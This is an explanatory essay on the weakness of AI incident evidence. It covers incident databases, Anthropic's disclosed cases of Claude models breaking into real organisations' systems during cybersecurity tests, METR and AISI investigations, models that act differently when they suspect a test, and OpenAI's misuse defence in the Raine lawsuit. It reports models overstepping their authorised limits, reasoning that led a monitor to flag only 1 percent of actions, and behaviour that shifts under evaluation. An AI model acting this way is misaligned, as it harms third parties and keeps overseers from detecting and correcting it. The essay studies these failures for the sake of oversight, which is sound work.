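Nobody samples AI harms the way Cornell sampled car wrecks. Anyone can submit a report to the best-known public list, the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to include. Most of the reports are links to news stories. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. A case usually reaches these lists only if somebody noticed the harm, connected it to an AI system and told a reporter. A person who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a medicine and gets sicker may never make the connection.

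AI companies have much better evidence because they can keep transcripts of what their models did, but they choose what to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically. State laws require reports only of incidents above a threshold of seriousness, which is why OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell outside California's law. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* notes that the OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria but does not explain how to establish the facts being reported.

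Even a complete list of AI incidents would give only a count, not a rate. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reports 233 incidents in 2024, up 56 percent from 2023, based on the AI Incident Database. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled, from about 100 million to 300 million. If the total number of AI users had grown that fast, incidents per user would have fallen by nearly half. The count may also have risen because reporters became more interested in AI, so the increase is compatible with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous.

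### Four break-ins during safety tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Anthropic started searching its own test records, and within a day it found three incidents. It published them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model was working on a cybersecurity exercise built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the model got into a real organization's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so neither could have reported it to a database or a regulator.

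In its July report, Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models. It said the models had mostly, and arguably with reason, mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped when it recognized that a target was real. On September 9 Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, after its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and checked whether they acted differently.

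| Model | July account | What the later experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real system but continued, in some runs reasoning that it must be part of the exercise | Went ahead much less often when given clues that nobody had authorized the attack |
| Mythos 5 | Believed it was in a simulation | Clearer signs of a real target made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
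| Internal research model | Stopped on its own once it recognized a real target | Continued in most of the reruns, so the stop may have been luck |

Anthropic now described two faults in the models: their reasoning skewed the evidence in favor of continuing, and they were reckless in pursuing a task. It said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what the model wrote about its beliefs. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

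The first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a batch of transcripts the search had left out, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search turned up nothing else as serious.

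A model's written reasoning can mislead an automated monitor that reviews its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors, run on the Mythos 5 transcript afterward, flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify them as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. An accident record based on the driver's account would have a similar problem.

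These incidents also show that a rate means little without the right denominator. The July report covered six runs out of 141,006, or one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a separate incident that month in its own tests of Mythos 5, this time with internet access switched on deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations. That is 21 percent, nearly 5,000 times the other rate. The two rates are not comparable, because the 141,006 runs covered several models and many kinds of task, and probably few of them combined an open connection with a task that the model could not finish inside the exercise. AISI's count also included acts less serious than a break-in. With only 43 runs, the underlying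 rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent.

### What an outside investigator would add

Anthropic reviewed the July incidents with Irregular, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was also running its own investigation. Both firms had contributed to the mistake they were reviewing. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent inquiry lasting at least eight weeks. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information.

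The prospect of this inquiry had already helped uncover the fourth incident. An outsider could also test explanations that suit the company. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains why the cause matters, using the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter that holds destructive actions for approval may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight will find a way around the filter. In July Anthropic had an interest in the explanation that needed the simpler fix, though to its credit its own researchers overturned that explanation.

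How much an outsider can tell the public depends on the terms of access. METR has done several outside reviews, including *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's view of its own models. Anthropic could veto or redact that review, but it redacted nothing. It did remove material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still disclose the removal. An air crash investigator with legal powers does not have to negotiate such terms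 with the airline.

A government investigator can have a conflict of interest too. AISI (2026) had to examine an incident in its own tests, and it published its findings on the same day as Anthropic's separate analysis. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports replications for the institute in which Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, which a company investigating only its own products would have had more trouble showing.

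### What a test before release can show

A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, or that it does so under particular conditions, but it is much worse at showing that the model won't. Suppose a model does serious harm in one of every 100,000 long tasks. A test of 150 runs would have about a 0.15 percent chance of catching it, while ten million such tasks in ordinary use would produce about 100 cases.

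Testers also have to think of the right conditions. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no solution within its limits. Once it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The first federal test for steering columns also missed a problem, the way they jammed at an angle. Testing can itself do damage, and the four break-ins happened during testing. METR's *Updates* lists a January 2025 post arguing that testing just before release does not manage the risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before public deployment.

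A steering column, however, behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the road. Software can make a whole car behave differently during a test. In 2015, American regulators caught Volkswagen selling diesels with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen installed that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

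In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic's own audits came closer to measuring whether the model acted on that possibility. They used readings of the model's internal activity to look for cases where recognizing a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found strong signs of this in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

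A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 percent to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If a model cheated 34 percent of the time when it thought a task was real and 7 percent when it thought it was a test, and it recognized 96 percent of tests, testers would measure a rate of about 8 percent, less than a quarter of the rate in real use.

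Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use, if it behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real and can tell a test from real use. In Anthropic's replications, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But the four break-ins showed that models can't always tell the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of tests explains why newer models did better in their replications. Until testers can separate these explanations, a falling rate of misconduct is weak evidence that models have improved.

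### Comparing models and counting catastrophes

Despite these problems, the public can compare AI models in ways that car buyers before 1966 could not compare cars. An outsider such as peralice can run the same task on two named models and publish both results within days. Anthropic's September report names eight of the company's own models and gives each one's rate of severe harm in a simulated exercise, from 12 percent to 82 percent. GM published nothing like that about its steering columns. These comparisons cover behavior in tests, and outsiders usually cannot examine a model that a company keeps for internal use, like the research model in the July report. Still, the half of the weak-data explanation that best fitted cars was that nobody could show which company had done worse, and that half fits AI much less well.

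The other half, that engineers did not know how to build a safer product, fits AI better than it did cars. Car crashes were common enough for Kahane to estimate the effect of a single part to within a few percentage points. The worst harms people fear from AI, such as a model permanently escaping human control or helping to start a pandemic, have no past cases to count. Ten years without such a catastrophe would be consistent with a yearly risk as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even that calculation assumes a constant yearly risk, which nobody expects while the models keep changing.

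DeHaven could partly make up for a shortage of cases with a formula from physics, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Anthropic searched training data going back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of its models' bent reasoning and found no definitive cause. Near misses like the four break-ins are therefore much more useful to AI developers than a minor collision was to a car engineer, and a company that keeps one to itself withholds some of the little evidence there is. But waiting for good injury statistics was already a poor reason for delay with cars, and it would make no sense for harms that developers have to prevent the first time.

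### Misuse as a defense

AI companies publish usage policies that forbid customers from using a model for purposes such as fraud or weapons development. These rules are reasonable as far as they go, because the same answer about chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, and someone who lies to a model to get help with a crime deserves most of the blame. Traffic laws were reasonable too, but the "three E's" did not address the design of the car.

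The fullest test of the misuse defense so far is the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They claimed, among other things, that ChatGPT was defectively designed because its memory, human-like manner and habit of agreeing encouraged him to depend on it, and because no safeguard ended the conversations even though OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. It pointed to terms that required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

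Defendants usually plead every defense they have, so OpenAI's answer is not good evidence of what its engineers think. Some of it also concerns causation, which is hard for the family to prove. If a court followed *Larsen* and held the company liable only for the added harm from its design, a jury would have to decide what would have happened with a better-designed chatbot. That is much harder than estimating what a shorter steering shaft would have done.

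The claim that the use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of the defense, because prohibiting a common use in the terms of use does not make it less foreseeable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came out after Adam Raine's death, but the flags on his messages suggest that OpenAI already expected such conversations. The *Larsen* court had rejected a similar defense for cars because collisions were statistically certain.

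OpenAI also treats this as a design problem in its own research. On the day the family sued, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations as parts of the model's safety training degraded. By its own automated grading, reported in October, an update raised the share of acceptable responses in difficult conversations about self-harm from 77 to 91 percent with no change in the users.

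The practice of blaming drivers for crashes therefore has a closer parallel in AI lawsuits than in AI companies' own safety tests. AI companies have been more open about their products' faults than carmakers were. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible instead of forcing its way through. The version without the exercises behaved slightly worse in tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision customers could not have made or known about. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct.
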